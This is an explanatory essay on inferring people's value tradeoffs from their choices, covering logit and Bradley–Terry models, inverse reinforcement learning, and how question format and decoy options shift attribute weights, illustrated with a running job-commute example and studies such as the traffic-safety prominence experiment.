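# Inferring human value tradeoffs from choices when attribute weights depend on context

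## Value tradeoffs and how choices are taken to reveal them

A value tradeoff is the amount of one good thing that a person would give up to get more of another. Travellers trade money against time, patients trade length of life against its quality, and car buyers trade price against safety. Economists, psychologists and, more recently, machine learning researchers try to infer such tradeoffs from people's choices. A known weakness of this approach is that the weight a person gives each consideration depends partly on the form of the question and the options available, so the same person can appear to hold different values.

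Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, ask how much of one objective a decision maker would give up to improve another by a fixed amount. Suppose job A pays $50,000 a year and requires 60 minutes of commuting a day, while job B pays $46,000 and requires 20. The jobs are otherwise alike. Salary and commuting time are the attributes, the differences between the options that matter to the chooser. A person who takes B gives up $4,000 a year to save 40 minutes a day, so those 40 minutes must be worth at least $4,000 a year to her, or $100 a year for each daily minute. This is a lower bound on her exchange rate, the amount of one attribute she would give up for one unit of another. With 230 working days in a year, it comes to about $26 an hour.

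### The additive value function

Predicting her other choices takes a rule that combines the attributes. The standard one is the additive value function:

V(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the levels of an option on n attributes, and each function vᵢ converts a level into an amount of value. The person prefers the option with the larger total. In the simplest version every vᵢ is a straight line, and for the two jobs the rule becomes

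V = (salary weight × salary) − (time weight × minutes)

A weight is how much V changes when an attribute changes by one unit. Cutting the commute by one minute raises V by the time weight, and cutting the salary by d dollars lowers V by d times the salary weight. The two changes cancel when d equals the time weight divided by the salary weight, so the exchange rate is a ratio of weights. *Estimating willingness-to-pay from discrete choice models* (Daly, Hess and Ortúzar, 2023) uses the same ratio in transport research, where it gives the money value of travel time. Doubling both weights changes neither the ratio nor any comparison between jobs, so perfectly consistent choices can provide information only about the ratio, not about the absolute size of the weights.

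A constant exchange rate between attributes is a simplifying assumption. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, by Bouyssou and Pirlot, describes a consultant looking for an office. He would accept five more minutes of commuting if the share of his clients living nearby rose from 70% to 78%. Starting from 78%, he would want a further 10 points for the same five minutes. His exchange rate rises from 1.6 points per minute to 2, and an additive function can represent this by giving each added point of client access less value than the one before. An additive function cannot represent a failure of independence, the condition that attributes on which two options are equal do not affect the preference between them. If the person in the job example preferred B, but switched to A once both employers offered the same car and driver, no additive function of salary, minutes and car would fit her preferences.

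Her choice of B over A sets only a floor. Further choices narrow the range, for instance if an analyst keeps job A fixed and varies the salary of the job with the 20-minute commute:

| Salary of the 20-minute job | Pay given up relative to A | Her choice | Implied exchange rate per daily minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $46,000 | $4,000 | 20-minute job | at least $100 |
| $43,000 | $7,000 | job A | at most $175 |
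| $44,000 | $6,000 | job A | at most $150 |
| $45,000 | $5,000 | 20-minute job | at least $125 |

Four answers place the rate between $125 and $150. Bouyssou and Pirlot compare this kind of procedure to measuring a rod against copies of a standard length. Each comparison shows that the rod's length falls between two marks, and finer marks narrow the range.

Each row of the table is a choice task, in which a person picks one of several options. The analyst could instead use a matching task, asking her to fill in the salary that would make the 20-minute job exactly as good as A. Her one answer would give a single value, whereas the four choices gave a range.

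Analysts infer revealed preferences from what people do when the outcome is real, and stated preferences from answers to hypothetical questions. The difference can matter a good deal. In *Home Sweet Home*, Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) used the job offers that US tech workers received and accepted to estimate that these workers would, on average, forgo 25% of their pay for hybrid or remote work. That is three to five times what previous studies had found, a gap they attribute partly to differences in method.

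### Noisy choices and the logit rule

Real people are less tidy than the table. Someone who faces the same pair of jobs on two different days may choose differently, and a single slip would make the bounds contradict each other. The usual remedy, which Train (2012), in *Logit*, sets out, is to split the utility of each option into a part V that the analyst can model and a part that the analyst treats as random. If the random parts are independent across options and follow a particular skewed bell curve, the extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities take the form of the logit rule:

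P(choose j) = exp(Vⱼ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(V_J)]

where J is the number of options. Suppose the salary weight is 0.5 per thousand dollars and the time weight is 0.06 per minute, which makes the exchange rate $120 per daily minute. Then V is 21.4 for job A and 21.8 for job B, and the person chooses B about 60% of the time. If B paid $44,000, she would choose it about 35% of the time.

An analyst who sees only those percentages can work backwards to the exchange rate. The log-odds of choosing B (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of A) fall from about 0.4 to about −0.6 when B's salary drops by $2,000, which gives a salary weight of 0.5 per thousand dollars. The log-odds would reach zero at a salary of $45,200, where a loss of $4,800 exactly offsets a gain of 40 minutes, so the exchange rate is $120 per minute. The absolute size of the weights now matters too, because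 larger weights make the modelled part of utility count for more relative to the noise. Doubling both weights leaves the rate at $120 but raises the 60% to 69%. With many choices and many attributes, analysts use maximum likelihood, which searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

With only two options, the logit rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each item has a strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If each strength is written as the exponential of a score, the log-odds of preferring one item to another equal the difference between their scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly classes the model as a binary logit. The model needs only one score per option, not a list of attributes. Developers of language models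 rely on this when they collect people's judgements between pairs of answers and fit a program that scores new answers. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe this as the standard approach, but add that people violate the model's assumptions in practice, for example by preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The scores only implicitly include whatever exchange rate the judges apply between, say, accuracy and brevity.

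Inverse reinforcement learning extends the same inference to sequences of actions. A person may take job A because it leads to a promotion, and an analyst who looked only at that choice would wrongly conclude that she hardly minds commuting. The method therefore replaces V with the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted value of what the person can expect to follow from it, and its most common form applies the logit rule to that sum. A reward function scores states and actions numerically by how good they are for the person, and the analyst looks for the one that best accounts for the behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this machine-learning method and an older family of econometric models give the same choice probabilities. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips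 to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. However, many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind will not show which one is correct.

### Two assumptions about the chooser

All of these methods treat the weights as belonging to the person and not to the question. Two assumptions make that precise.

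Procedure invariance is the assumption that logically equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference order. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published in 1988) explains it by analogy with physical measurement. An object has a definite weight, so all sound methods of weighing two objects should agree on which is heavier. The assumption can be tested with the jobs. If the person chooses B over A, she must name a salary of no more than $46,000 for the 20-minute job in the matching task.

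Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is offered. The logit rule implies this because the ratio of B's probability to A's is exp(V_B − V_A), which does not involve any other option. According to Train, Luce first derived the rule from this property in 1959. Suppose a third employer offers $45,000 with a 25-minute commute, which is worse than B on both attributes. Under the logit rule, this offer may draw choices from both A and B, but the odds between A and B must stay at about 3 to 2. Experiments on the attraction effect, however, have found that such an inferior option can raise the share of choices that go to the option it resembles.

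The assumption can also fail when the weights have not changed. In a standard example, given in TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, a traveller can take a car or a blue bus, and then a red bus with identical service is added. If the car and the blue bus were equally popular before, the logit rule now gives each of the three options one third, whereas we would expect the car to keep its half and the buses to share the rest. The traveller's weights for time and cost are the same as before, but the two buses share whatever the analyst has left out of V, so their random parts are correlated. According to the manual for the statistics package Stata, only models with independent errors satisfy the assumption. A violation alone therefore does not prove that weights have shifted.

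### One person, two exchange rates

Suppose the person who chose B over A also completes the matching task, and says the 20-minute job would be exactly as good as A if it paid $47,600. She would then be giving up $2,400 to save 40 minutes a day, or $60 per daily minute, whereas her choice implied at least $100. No single pair of weights produces both her choice and her matching answer, because at $60 per minute the shorter commute is worth only $2,400 to her, and she should have rejected B, which pays $4,000 less than A.

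A shift in the salary weight would explain both answers. If the time weight stays at 0.06 per minute, and the salary weight is 0.5 per thousand dollars when she chooses and 1.0 when she fills in a salary, then the exchange rate is $120 per minute in choice and $60 in matching. There is some reason to expect a shift in this direction, because Slovic, Griffin and Tversky found in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* that an attribute weighs more when it matches the scale on which people respond, and she gave her matching answer in dollars. Other mechanisms can push the opposite way, such as the prominence effect, in which the more important attribute weighs more in choice than in matching.

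One mismatch could be noise, but a gap that recurs in the same direction could not, and it can change which option looks better for her. If her employer proposed to move her to an office that saved 40 minutes a day, for $3,200 less a year, the move would be worthwhile at the rate inferred from her choices but not at the rate from matching. An analyst who pooled both kinds of answer would get a rate in between that describes her behaviour in neither task, and collecting more answers would only make that rate more precise.

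### Why weights vary

Weights can differ across a set of choices simply because different people made the choices. One worker may consistently value a daily minute at $60 and another at $120. Analysts often handle this with a mixed logit, a model in which the weights follow a distribution across the population. Daly and colleagues point out that a normal distribution for the cost weight implies that some people like paying more. They also point out that if the distribution allows cost weights close to zero, the average exchange rate may be undefined, because the cost weight is its denominator.

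A person's weights can also change because her circumstances have changed what is at stake. After she has a child, 40 minutes at home in the evening are a different good than before. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of diners who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Describing the options more fully removes the apparent inconsistency. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame nearly all such failures of independence on a poor choice of attributes.

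Attribute weights can also change when the presentation changes but the stakes stay the same. A job advertisement can give the difference in commuting time as 40 minutes a day or as 153 hours a year. If the larger number makes the commute count for more, nothing about the jobs explains the change. Context-dependent weighting refers only to changes in attribute weights caused by the form of the question or by the other options present.

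*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports a study in which respondents chose between two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 10 die during or soon after the operation and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, none die during treatment but only 22 are alive after five years. The choice trades immediate risk against long-term survival. Of the respondents who saw these outcomes as numbers of survivors, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who saw them as numbers of deaths. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people give more weight to cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero than to raising the immediate survival rate from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients. Each respondent saw only one version, so the result shows the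 average shift but not how much any individual's preference changed.

They treat two descriptions as presenting the same problem if the decision maker would, on reflection, agree that they do. The two sets of cancer statistics clearly meet this test. Lists of options are harder to judge. A newcomer to a city who sees ten job offers with long commutes may reasonably conclude that short commutes are rare there. The list has then changed her beliefs, and perhaps also her attribute weights.

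## Choosing the form of the question

An analyst can measure how much pay a person would give up for a shorter commute by asking her to choose between two jobs, fill in the salary that would make them equally attractive, or rate each one on a scale. The form of the question shifts the weights she gives to pay and commute time, often in a predictable direction. These shifts violate procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preferences, so the analyst can't simply use whichever form is most convenient.

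Someone who picks one of two options only has to decide which is better. Slovic (1974), in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, proposed that people settle difficult choices by taking the option that is better on the more important attribute. He followed Tversky's argument that people like rules that are easy to apply and justify. A manager who buys the safer of two machines can say that safety comes first, without working out how much safety each dollar buys.

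The principle "safety comes first" does not help her in a matching task, where she has to name the price at which the safer machine would be exactly as good as the cheaper one. To do that, she has to compare the size of the safety gain with the size of a price difference. Slovic suggested that the need to justify a choice may not affect exchange rates from matching, so those rates may imply choices that people would not actually make. The prominence effect is the extra weight that the more important attribute gets in choice compared with matching.

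### Putting a price on a life

Tversky and colleagues tested for the effect with six problems. Each offered two options, one better on the more important (primary) attribute and the other better on the less important (secondary) one. Some respondents chose between the options, and others did a matching task with the same pair. Because different people did the two tasks, nobody could try to make their answers consistent across them.

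A matching answer also implies which of the original options the respondent should prefer, depending on whether it falls above or below the value the choosers saw. Procedure invariance therefore predicts the same split in both groups, apart from sampling error. On average over the six problems, 62% of choosers took the option that was better on the primary attribute, but only 24% of matching answers implied a preference for it.

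In one problem, programme X would reduce traffic deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. X costs $43 million more and saves 70 more lives, so anyone who chooses it is willing to pay about $0.61 million for each additional life. Two thirds of the people asked to choose picked X. In the matching task, a respondent who filled in $40 million as the cost of X would be paying an extra $28 million to save 70 lives, or $0.4 million per life, so she should reject X at $55 million. In 96% of cases, the matching answer implied a value below $0.61 million per life. A government that surveyed the public by choice would conclude that most people wanted the more expensive programme, whereas a survey by matching would suggest that hardly anyone did.

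Maaravi and Heller (2021), in *Studying the prominence effect amid the COVID-19 crisis*, gave British participants the same problem in April 2020, with COVID-19 deaths in place of traffic deaths and pounds in place of dollars. Among those who chose, 47% took the more expensive programme, fewer than in the original. Maaravi and Heller suggest that the lockdown had made financial costs more salient. Among those who matched, 98% thought £55 million too high, so a large gap between the tasks remained. When participants imagined themselves as policymakers in the treasury, the share choosing the more expensive programme fell to 31%, but the average matching answer stayed at about £16 million, so matching was less sensitive to the role people had in mind.

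The matching answers were not obviously more accurate, however. An answer of £16 million for X is only £4 million more than Y costs, and X saves 70 more lives, which implies a value of about £60,000 a life. Y itself spends £12 million to save 30 people, or £400,000 each, so anyone who really valued a life at £60,000 should have objected to both programmes. More likely, many people started from Y's £12 million cost and did not adjust far enough. If so, the matching task understated the value they place on a life, regardless of how accurate the choice task was.

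Anchoring on the other programme's cost cannot explain the whole gap. According to Maaravi and Heller, Tversky and colleagues found the prominence effect whichever attribute they left blank. When the missing number is a death toll, people who adjust too little from the other programme's toll will name too small a difference in deaths, which makes each life appear more valuable rather than less.

### The contingent weighting model

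To measure the shift, Tversky and colleagues proposed a contingent weighting model, in which each task has its own attribute weights. In the linear case, an option with level x₁ on the primary attribute and x₂ on the secondary attribute has the values

V_choice = a_c x₁ + b_c x₂

V_matching = a_m x₁ + b_m x₂

with both levels coded so that more is better. The shift between the tasks is a ratio of ratios:

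θ = (b_c / a_c) / (b_m / a_m)

θ is the relative weight of the secondary attribute in choice divided by its relative weight in matching. The relative weight is the same in both tasks if θ is 1, and the secondary attribute has no weight in choice if θ is 0. A person's exchange rate, in units of the secondary attribute per unit of the primary one, is a/b, so her rate in choice equals her rate in matching divided by θ.

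When different people choose and match, no respondent supplies both rates, so the analyst has to estimate θ by comparing the groups. The matching answers to the traffic problem give a spread of rates, in dollars per life. Under the model, a person whose matching rate is r will choose X if r/θ is more than $0.61 million. With θ equal to 1, only about 4% of the matching group would choose X. The analyst can lower θ until the predicted share equals the two thirds of the choice group who chose X. This method assumes that the two groups are alike and that everyone's weights shift by the same factor.

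For the traffic problem, the estimate of θ is 0.19, so the value of a life that an analyst infers from choices is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, times the value he infers from matching. If a respondent's matching answer for X is $26 million, which implies $0.2 million a life, the model predicts that she will choose as if a life were worth about $1.05 million. A road barrier that costs $0.5 million for each life it saves would be worth building at the value inferred from her choices, but too expensive at the value inferred from her matching answer.

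The shift was much smaller in a problem about hiring an engineer, where one candidate had more technical knowledge and the other was better at human relations. θ was 0.82, so the exchange rate was only 22% higher in choice than in matching. Perhaps people find it easier to compare two test scores than to compare deaths with dollars, or feel less need to defend a preference for technical knowledge. Because θ differs between problems, an analyst cannot use an estimate from one to correct the answers in another.

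### Choosing between options of equal value

The 67% and 4% in the traffic problem came from two different groups, so they don't identify any person whose two answers conflict. Slovic's earlier experiments, published in 1975, gave both tasks to the same people. In one experiment, 101 students first equated ten pairs of options by filling in a missing value. The pairs included gift packages of cash and coupons, and routes to work that differed in distance and time. The students then chose one option from each pair, and a week later divided 100 points between the two attributes to show how important each was. Of the first choices, 78% went to the option that was better on the attribute the student considered more important. This figure ranged from 64% for a pair of athletes to 88% for the gift packages, and tended to be higher where the attributes differed more in importance. When the students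 chose again in the second session, 80% of their choices were the same as before, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

The students may have been careless when they filled in the missing values, so Slovic trained 14 smokers to draw indifference curves, each of which joins all the combinations of money and cigarettes that a person considers equally good. The curves partly determined the smokers' pay, which gave them a reason to draw carefully. Even so, he dropped five smokers because their curves depended so heavily on the combination they started from. Of the other nine, five reliably took the combination with more money when they chose between points on their own curves, and one reliably took more cigarettes. In a last experiment, instead of using matching, Slovic told 11 staff members at his institute to assume that one typist's advantage in quality exactly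 offset another's advantage in speed, and 10 chose the typist who produced better-looking work. Some of their explanations suggested that they had not fully accepted the assumption, so he interviewed six more people and corrected them whenever they tried to reinterpret the problem. Five still chose quality, and the sixth proposed a coin toss.

In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) applied the same design to medical treatments. Participants read about two cancer treatments that differed only in cost and risk of death. One killed 1% of patients and cost 1 million Swedish kronor per patient. The other killed none, and participants named the cost at which it would be equally attractive. An answer of 1.2 million implied a value of 20 million kronor per death avoided, since the extra 200,000 per patient would save one patient in a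 hundred. Later in the survey, participants chose between the two treatments at the cost they had named. Among the Swedish public, 90% chose the safer treatment, as did 94% in a second scenario, where the risk was paralysis from treatment for a slipped disc. Among specialists in health-care priorities from several countries, the figures were 81% and 86%. Most of the specialists had practical or research experience of setting priorities, which seems to have reduced the effect only slightly.

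Such high percentages could arise even if the weights were the same in both tasks. A person who really finds two treatments equally good loses nothing by taking the safer one, so she may break every tie that way. Slovic recognised that justifiability might matter only when nothing else settles the decision. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, raise a similar objection to more recent experiments with this design.

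In the traffic problem, people chose between two programmes with fixed costs, and at those costs 96% of the matching answers favoured Y. If the two groups were comparable, very few of the choosers can have been indifferent, so a habit of breaking ties cannot explain why two thirds chose X. To get similar evidence from individuals, Persson and colleagues suggest asking how much more the safer treatment would have to cost before the person switched to the riskier one. Someone who was only breaking a tie should switch as soon as the cost rises noticeably. Their experiment did not include this question, so it shows how many people depart from their stated indifference point but not how far.

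The Swedish figures also leave out many participants. Of the 1,217 people in the public sample, only 660 gave usable matching answers in the cancer scenario and 844 in the slipped-disc scenario. The rest named a cost for the safer treatment that was no higher than the riskier one's, which, taken literally, means they placed no value on safety. Persson and colleagues had said in advance that they would exclude such answers, and they believe most were protests. Later choices by these participants would not have helped, because a treatment that is safer and costs no more is the obvious one to take. The loss is still serious for an analyst who needs exchange rates, because the matching task provided none for 46% of the public in the cancer scenario, quite possibly including people who care a great deal about safety and refused to put a price on it. About 15% of the specialists who completed the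 survey gave unusable answers in that scenario.

In both scenarios the safer treatment removed the risk entirely. Persson and colleagues expect that the effect might be weaker if the risks were, say, 1% and 2%.

### Ratings, prices and the units of the answer

Besides choice and matching, Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, had people state how strongly they preferred one option to another, rate the options, or give their value in money. Like choices, statements of strength of preference favoured the primary attribute more than matching did. Monetary values resembled matching answers, and ratings came in between. Fischer and Hawkins conclude that the prominence effect is a general difference between qualitative and quantitative tasks. They explain it by strategy compatibility, the idea that people reason in the way that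 suits the task, looking for a decisive reason when asked which option is better and weighing amounts when asked to produce an amount.

Scale compatibility is a different mechanism, in which an attribute gains weight because its units match those of the answer. Slovic and colleagues demonstrated it with forecasts, which don't depend on people's values. They gave 77 students the market value of 12 large companies in dollars, together with each company's rank by profit. Half predicted each company's next market value in dollars, and half predicted its rank by market value. The relative weight of the dollar figure was 0.64 in the dollar predictions and 0.32 in the rank predictions. One possible cause is that people start from the number already in the right units and adjust it too little. That does not seem to be the only cause, because a small effect appeared even when nobody had to produce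 a number. When choosing between two students, people picked the one with the better grade in another course 56% of the time if asked who would get the higher grade in history, and 49% of the time if asked who would have the higher class rank.

The best-known result that scale compatibility may explain is the preference reversal, in which people favor a different option when only the way of asking changes. In one example, people compare a gamble with 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 to one with 11 chances in 36 of winning $16. Most choose the safer gamble, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, most ask more for the gamble with the $16 prize. About half of the participants in such experiments state prices that contradict their own choices. Researchers have reproduced the reversal many times, including on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic and colleagues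 think people give the prize more weight when setting a price because the prize and the price are both in dollars.

When the missing value in the traffic problem is a cost, the prominence effect and scale compatibility both make cost count for more relative to lives. Matching reduces the weight of lives, the more important attribute, and answering in dollars increases the weight of cost. The two effects conflict when the missing value is an amount of money and money is the more important attribute. In the job example, salary counted for more in the person's matching answer than in her choice, which fits scale compatibility. If salary is also the more important attribute to her, the prominence effect predicts the opposite. Fischer and Hawkins found that the prominence effect was much stronger than scale compatibility in decisions without risk. An analyst can test for scale compatibility directly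 by having some respondents fill in a salary and others fill in a number of minutes.

### One option at a time, or side by side

An analyst must also decide whether respondents see the options together. Some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Most applicants learn little from a 6% pension contribution in a job advertisement until they see another advertisement offering 11%, but they can tell that a two-hour commute is long on its own. According to Hsee's evaluability account, which Lemli and Landy summarise, hard-to-judge attributes weigh more in joint evaluation, where people see the options side by side, than in separate evaluation, where they see only one. In one study that Lemli and Landy review, people gave more weight to a procedure's success rate and less to travel distance when they judged health-care providers together than when they judged them one after another.

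In three studies, Lemli and Landy asked a total of 500 participants how ethical it was to fund various cancer treatments. In each pair, one treatment saved more patients and the other caused less suffering. Participants gave survival more weight when they saw the treatments side by side than in sequence, as evaluability would predict. They also gave it more weight in matching than in choice or rating.

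The matching result appears to conflict with the prominence effect. Many people would say that survival is the more important attribute, in which case it should have counted for more in choice than in matching. Lemli and Landy reply that it is unclear which attribute is prominent here. Suffering might be, since it arouses strong feelings and requires no calculation. But if researchers could decide which attribute was prominent after seeing the results, no result could count against the effect, so an independent measure of importance is essential. Slovic's students provided one by dividing 100 points between the attributes, but only after their first round of choices, which may have influenced the ratings.

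Lemli and Landy also point out that many comparisons of choice with rating change the display as well as the response scale. People who choose see both options together, while people who rate often see one at a time, so a difference in their answers may come from the display. An analyst comparing the two forms should therefore show the options in the same way in both.

Some scholars doubt that such differences are reversals of preference. A matching task may lead people to ask what something is worth, while a choice makes them ask which option they want, and these answers can differ without contradiction. A person might agree that one car should cost more than another and still prefer to own the cheaper one. Lemli and Landy asked about ethics partly to avoid this problem. They argue that people answer the same moral question whether they choose between two treatments or say how many more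 patients a painful treatment must save to be justified.

### Choosing and rejecting

Eldar Shafir argued in 1993 that asking people which of two options they would reject, rather than which they would choose, shifts the weights they give to attributes, because people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject. He compared "enriched" options, which had pronounced strengths and weaknesses, with "impoverished" ones that were unremarkable. In one problem, respondents decided which of two divorced parents should have custody of a child. One parent was average in most respects. The other had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, recall that the share of respondents who awarded custody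 to the enriched parent and the share who denied it added up to 119%. The total would be 100% if choosing and rejecting were complementary.

Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 online participants. Two problems gave results similar to the original, two gave the opposite result, and four showed no effect, so the average effect was practically zero. The pattern fitted Wedell's (1997) hypothesis better than Shafir's. Wedell suggested that people need more justification for choosing an option than for rejecting one, and so give more weight to the differences between the options when they choose. An enriched option that is better overall would then do even better in choice than in rejection, and one that is worse overall would do even worse, which would explain why the effect changed direction from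 problem to problem.

Shafir and Cheek reply that the descriptions had changed in meaning over the intervening 30 years. In new surveys, people rated average working hours and a reasonable rapport with the child as quite positive, so the supposedly unremarkable parent had become attractive. They then rewrote the custody problem with attributes that current respondents rated as the theory required. In one version, 71% of one group awarded custody to the enriched parent and 57% of another group denied it, a total of 128%. In a second version, the total was 119%. Careless reading alone cannot account for the 128%, because only a minority would deny custody to a parent whom the majority prefers, unless most people misread the question.

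The new data make the effect hard to dismiss, but they do not show how common it is. Shafir and Cheek present new results for only one of the eight problems, and they give no ratings from the 1990s to compare with the current ones. An analyst who collects both choices and rejections can check for the effect by asking a random half of the respondents which option they would take and the other half which they would turn down. If the share who would take an option and the share who would turn it down do not add up to 100%, the analyst should not treat a rejection of one job as a choice of the other.

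### Different weights or a different rule

The explanations so far assume that people always combine attributes in the same way and that only the weights change. In *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992) propose the reverse for gambles. In their theory, a prize's utility and a probability's perceived size stay the same across tasks, but people add the two when they rate a gamble's attractiveness and multiply them when they set a price.

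The two rules make different predictions about what a larger prize is worth. Suppose the prize in a gamble that pays $3 or nothing rises to $56.70. If people multiply, and utility is proportional to money, the increase is worth about 19 times as much when the chance of winning is 94% as when it is 5%. If they add, it raises the gamble's rating by the same number of points in both cases. Mellers and colleagues tested this with 36 gambles that combined six prizes with six probabilities. About 40 students in each of four groups either rated the gambles or stated the most they would pay to play them. Plotted against prize size, the average ratings formed nearly parallel lines for the six probabilities, as the additive rule predicts. A multiplicative rule described the prices. In a later experiment, which included gambles with losses, the order of the ratings changed in a way that suggested more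 people had begun to multiply.

Mellers and colleagues conclude that their data are inconsistent with contingent weighting. They acknowledge that Tversky and colleagues also described a more general model, in which the rule can vary from task to task. They object that this model does not predict when the rule will change. Their own evidence comes from ratings and prices of gambles, so it does not establish how people choose between road-safety programmes.

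Some of the choosers in the traffic problem may have ignored cost and compared only the numbers of deaths, rather than giving cost a small weight. An analyst could test this by making programme X more expensive. People who weigh cost at all will be less likely to choose X as its cost rises, while people who look only at deaths will choose it at any cost. If some choosers do ignore cost, the estimate of 0.19 is an average over people who follow different rules, and it would change with the costs in the question. Contingent weighting would then summarise the answers to this problem but would not predict the answers to another.

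### What speaks for each form

Choice tasks suit an analyst who wants to predict choices. Voters and job applicants usually pick from the options in front of them, and their wish to make a justifiable decision is likely to affect them both in the survey and outside it. Choices are also easy to make, even for people who would refuse to name a price for safety. The main disadvantage is that each choice gives only a bound on the exchange rate. If the more important attribute dominates, many choices may give the same kind of bound, as when a respondent takes the safer option every time.

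Matching suits decisions that require a number, such as setting a budget or a compensation payment. One answer gives a complete exchange rate, and the respondent has to consider how much of each attribute is at stake. Maaravi and Heller recommend it to policymakers for that reason. The analyst should leave different attributes blank for different respondents to see how far the answers depend on the units. The analyst should also report how many people gave unusable answers, and compare their choices on other questions with everyone else's.

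Ratings are quick to collect when there are many options, and they roughly indicate how far apart two options are. They probably give the primary attribute less weight than choices do and more than matching does, but respondents may use the scale differently. Chatbot developers face a similar decision when they ask people to rate or rank answers. Asking directly for a monetary value is convenient when the result has to be in money, but people may then give too much weight to attributes already expressed in money.

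Showing options side by side helps people use information they could not judge in isolation, such as the success rate of an operation. But their answers may predict their later choices poorly if they will then see the options one at a time. For example, a patient whose doctor mentions only one hospital will probably give more weight to travel than a survey comparing two hospitals would suggest. Asking people which options they would reject is most useful when the real decision is also a process of elimination, as when an employer draws up a shortlist.

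If the budget allows two forms, the analyst can randomly assign respondents to choose or to match, and estimate θ for the problem at hand. The analyst could combine the answers if θ were close to 1, but would have to report two exchange rates if it were something like 0.19. Which rate should guide a decision depends partly on whether deciding by the prominent attribute is an error.

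## Choosing which options to show together

Showing three or four options in each choice task gives the analyst more comparisons per answer than showing two, because each answer places one option above several others. But a third option can change how people choose between the first two, so the exchange rate the analyst infers can depend partly on which options he included.

### Three effects of a third option

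In the running example, the person chooses between job A ($50,000, 60 minutes of commuting a day) and job B ($46,000, 20 minutes). If avoiding each daily minute of commuting is worth $120 to the person, the odds that they choose B over A are about 1.5.

In the attraction effect, adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. If the third employer offered $45,000 with a 25-minute commute, more people would choose B, since only B beats that offer on both attributes. Researchers call B the target, A the competitor and the inferior job the decoy. In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when a more extreme one puts it in the middle. This would happen to B if the third employer offered $44,000 for work done entirely from home. In the similarity effect, a new option takes choices mainly from the one it resembles. A job paying $46,500 with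 a 25-minute commute would compete with B for people who dislike commuting, so A's share of choices would rise relative to B's.

An analyst who assumes fixed weights will treat all of these changes as information about the person's values. If he uses a salary weight of 0.5 per thousand dollars, as before, the logit rule gives an exchange rate of 100 + 50 × ln(odds of B over A) dollars per daily minute. The table assumes, for illustration, that attraction and compromise each change the odds by a factor of 1.5, and that a near-copy takes half of B's choices.

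| Third job | Effect | Odds of B over A | Inferred rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.5 | $120 |
| $45,000, 25 minutes | Attraction, towards B | 2.25 | $141 |
| $49,000, 65 minutes | Attraction, towards A | 1.0 | $100 |
| $44,000, no commute | Compromise, towards B | 2.25 | $141 |
| $54,000, 100 minutes | Compromise, towards A | 1.0 | $100 |
| $46,500, 25 minutes | Similarity, towards A | 0.75 | $86 |

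The compromise effect can also mislead the analyst in a less obvious way. A person who values each minute saved at $120 should prefer the home-based job to B, since the last 20 minutes are worth $2,400 to her and cost $2,000. If she takes B because it is in the middle, the analyst will infer that the first 40 minutes saved are worth at least $100 each and the last 20 at most $100 each. He may well conclude that she cares less about each further minute as her commute gets shorter. That preference is reasonable, and nothing in this set of jobs would contradict it. He would discover the mistake only by showing A and B with the $54,000 job, which puts A in the middle.

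The similarity effect can occur without any change in weights, as with the red and blue buses, but the analyst still infers the wrong rate.

### The original experiments

Amos Tversky demonstrated the similarity effect in 1972. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood and colleagues, 2013) reports that all eight of Tversky's participants showed it when choosing between gambles and six of eight when choosing between candidates, but only three of eight in a perceptual task. Trueblood and colleagues then looked for the attraction, similarity and compromise effects in a task where taste plays no part, asking students which of three rectangles had the largest area. The target and competitor were equally large on average. The attraction and similarity effects appeared, and the compromise effect was just short of statistical significance. At least some of what happens in these experiments is therefore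 error rather than a considered response to the options.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) introduced the attraction effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. In this effect, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one option, but not the other, makes people more likely to choose the first option. This violates regularity, the principle that adding an option cannot make anyone more likely to choose an existing one. Regularity is weaker than independence of irrelevant alternatives, and models that handle the red bus/blue bus problem still satisfy it. They gave 153 business students choices in six product categories. In the beer category, one six-pack cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy for the cheaper beer cost the same but had a rating of only 40. Across the categories, a decoy raised the share of the option it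 was meant to favor by about 9 percentage points on average, and one car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Only 2% of choices went to the decoys.

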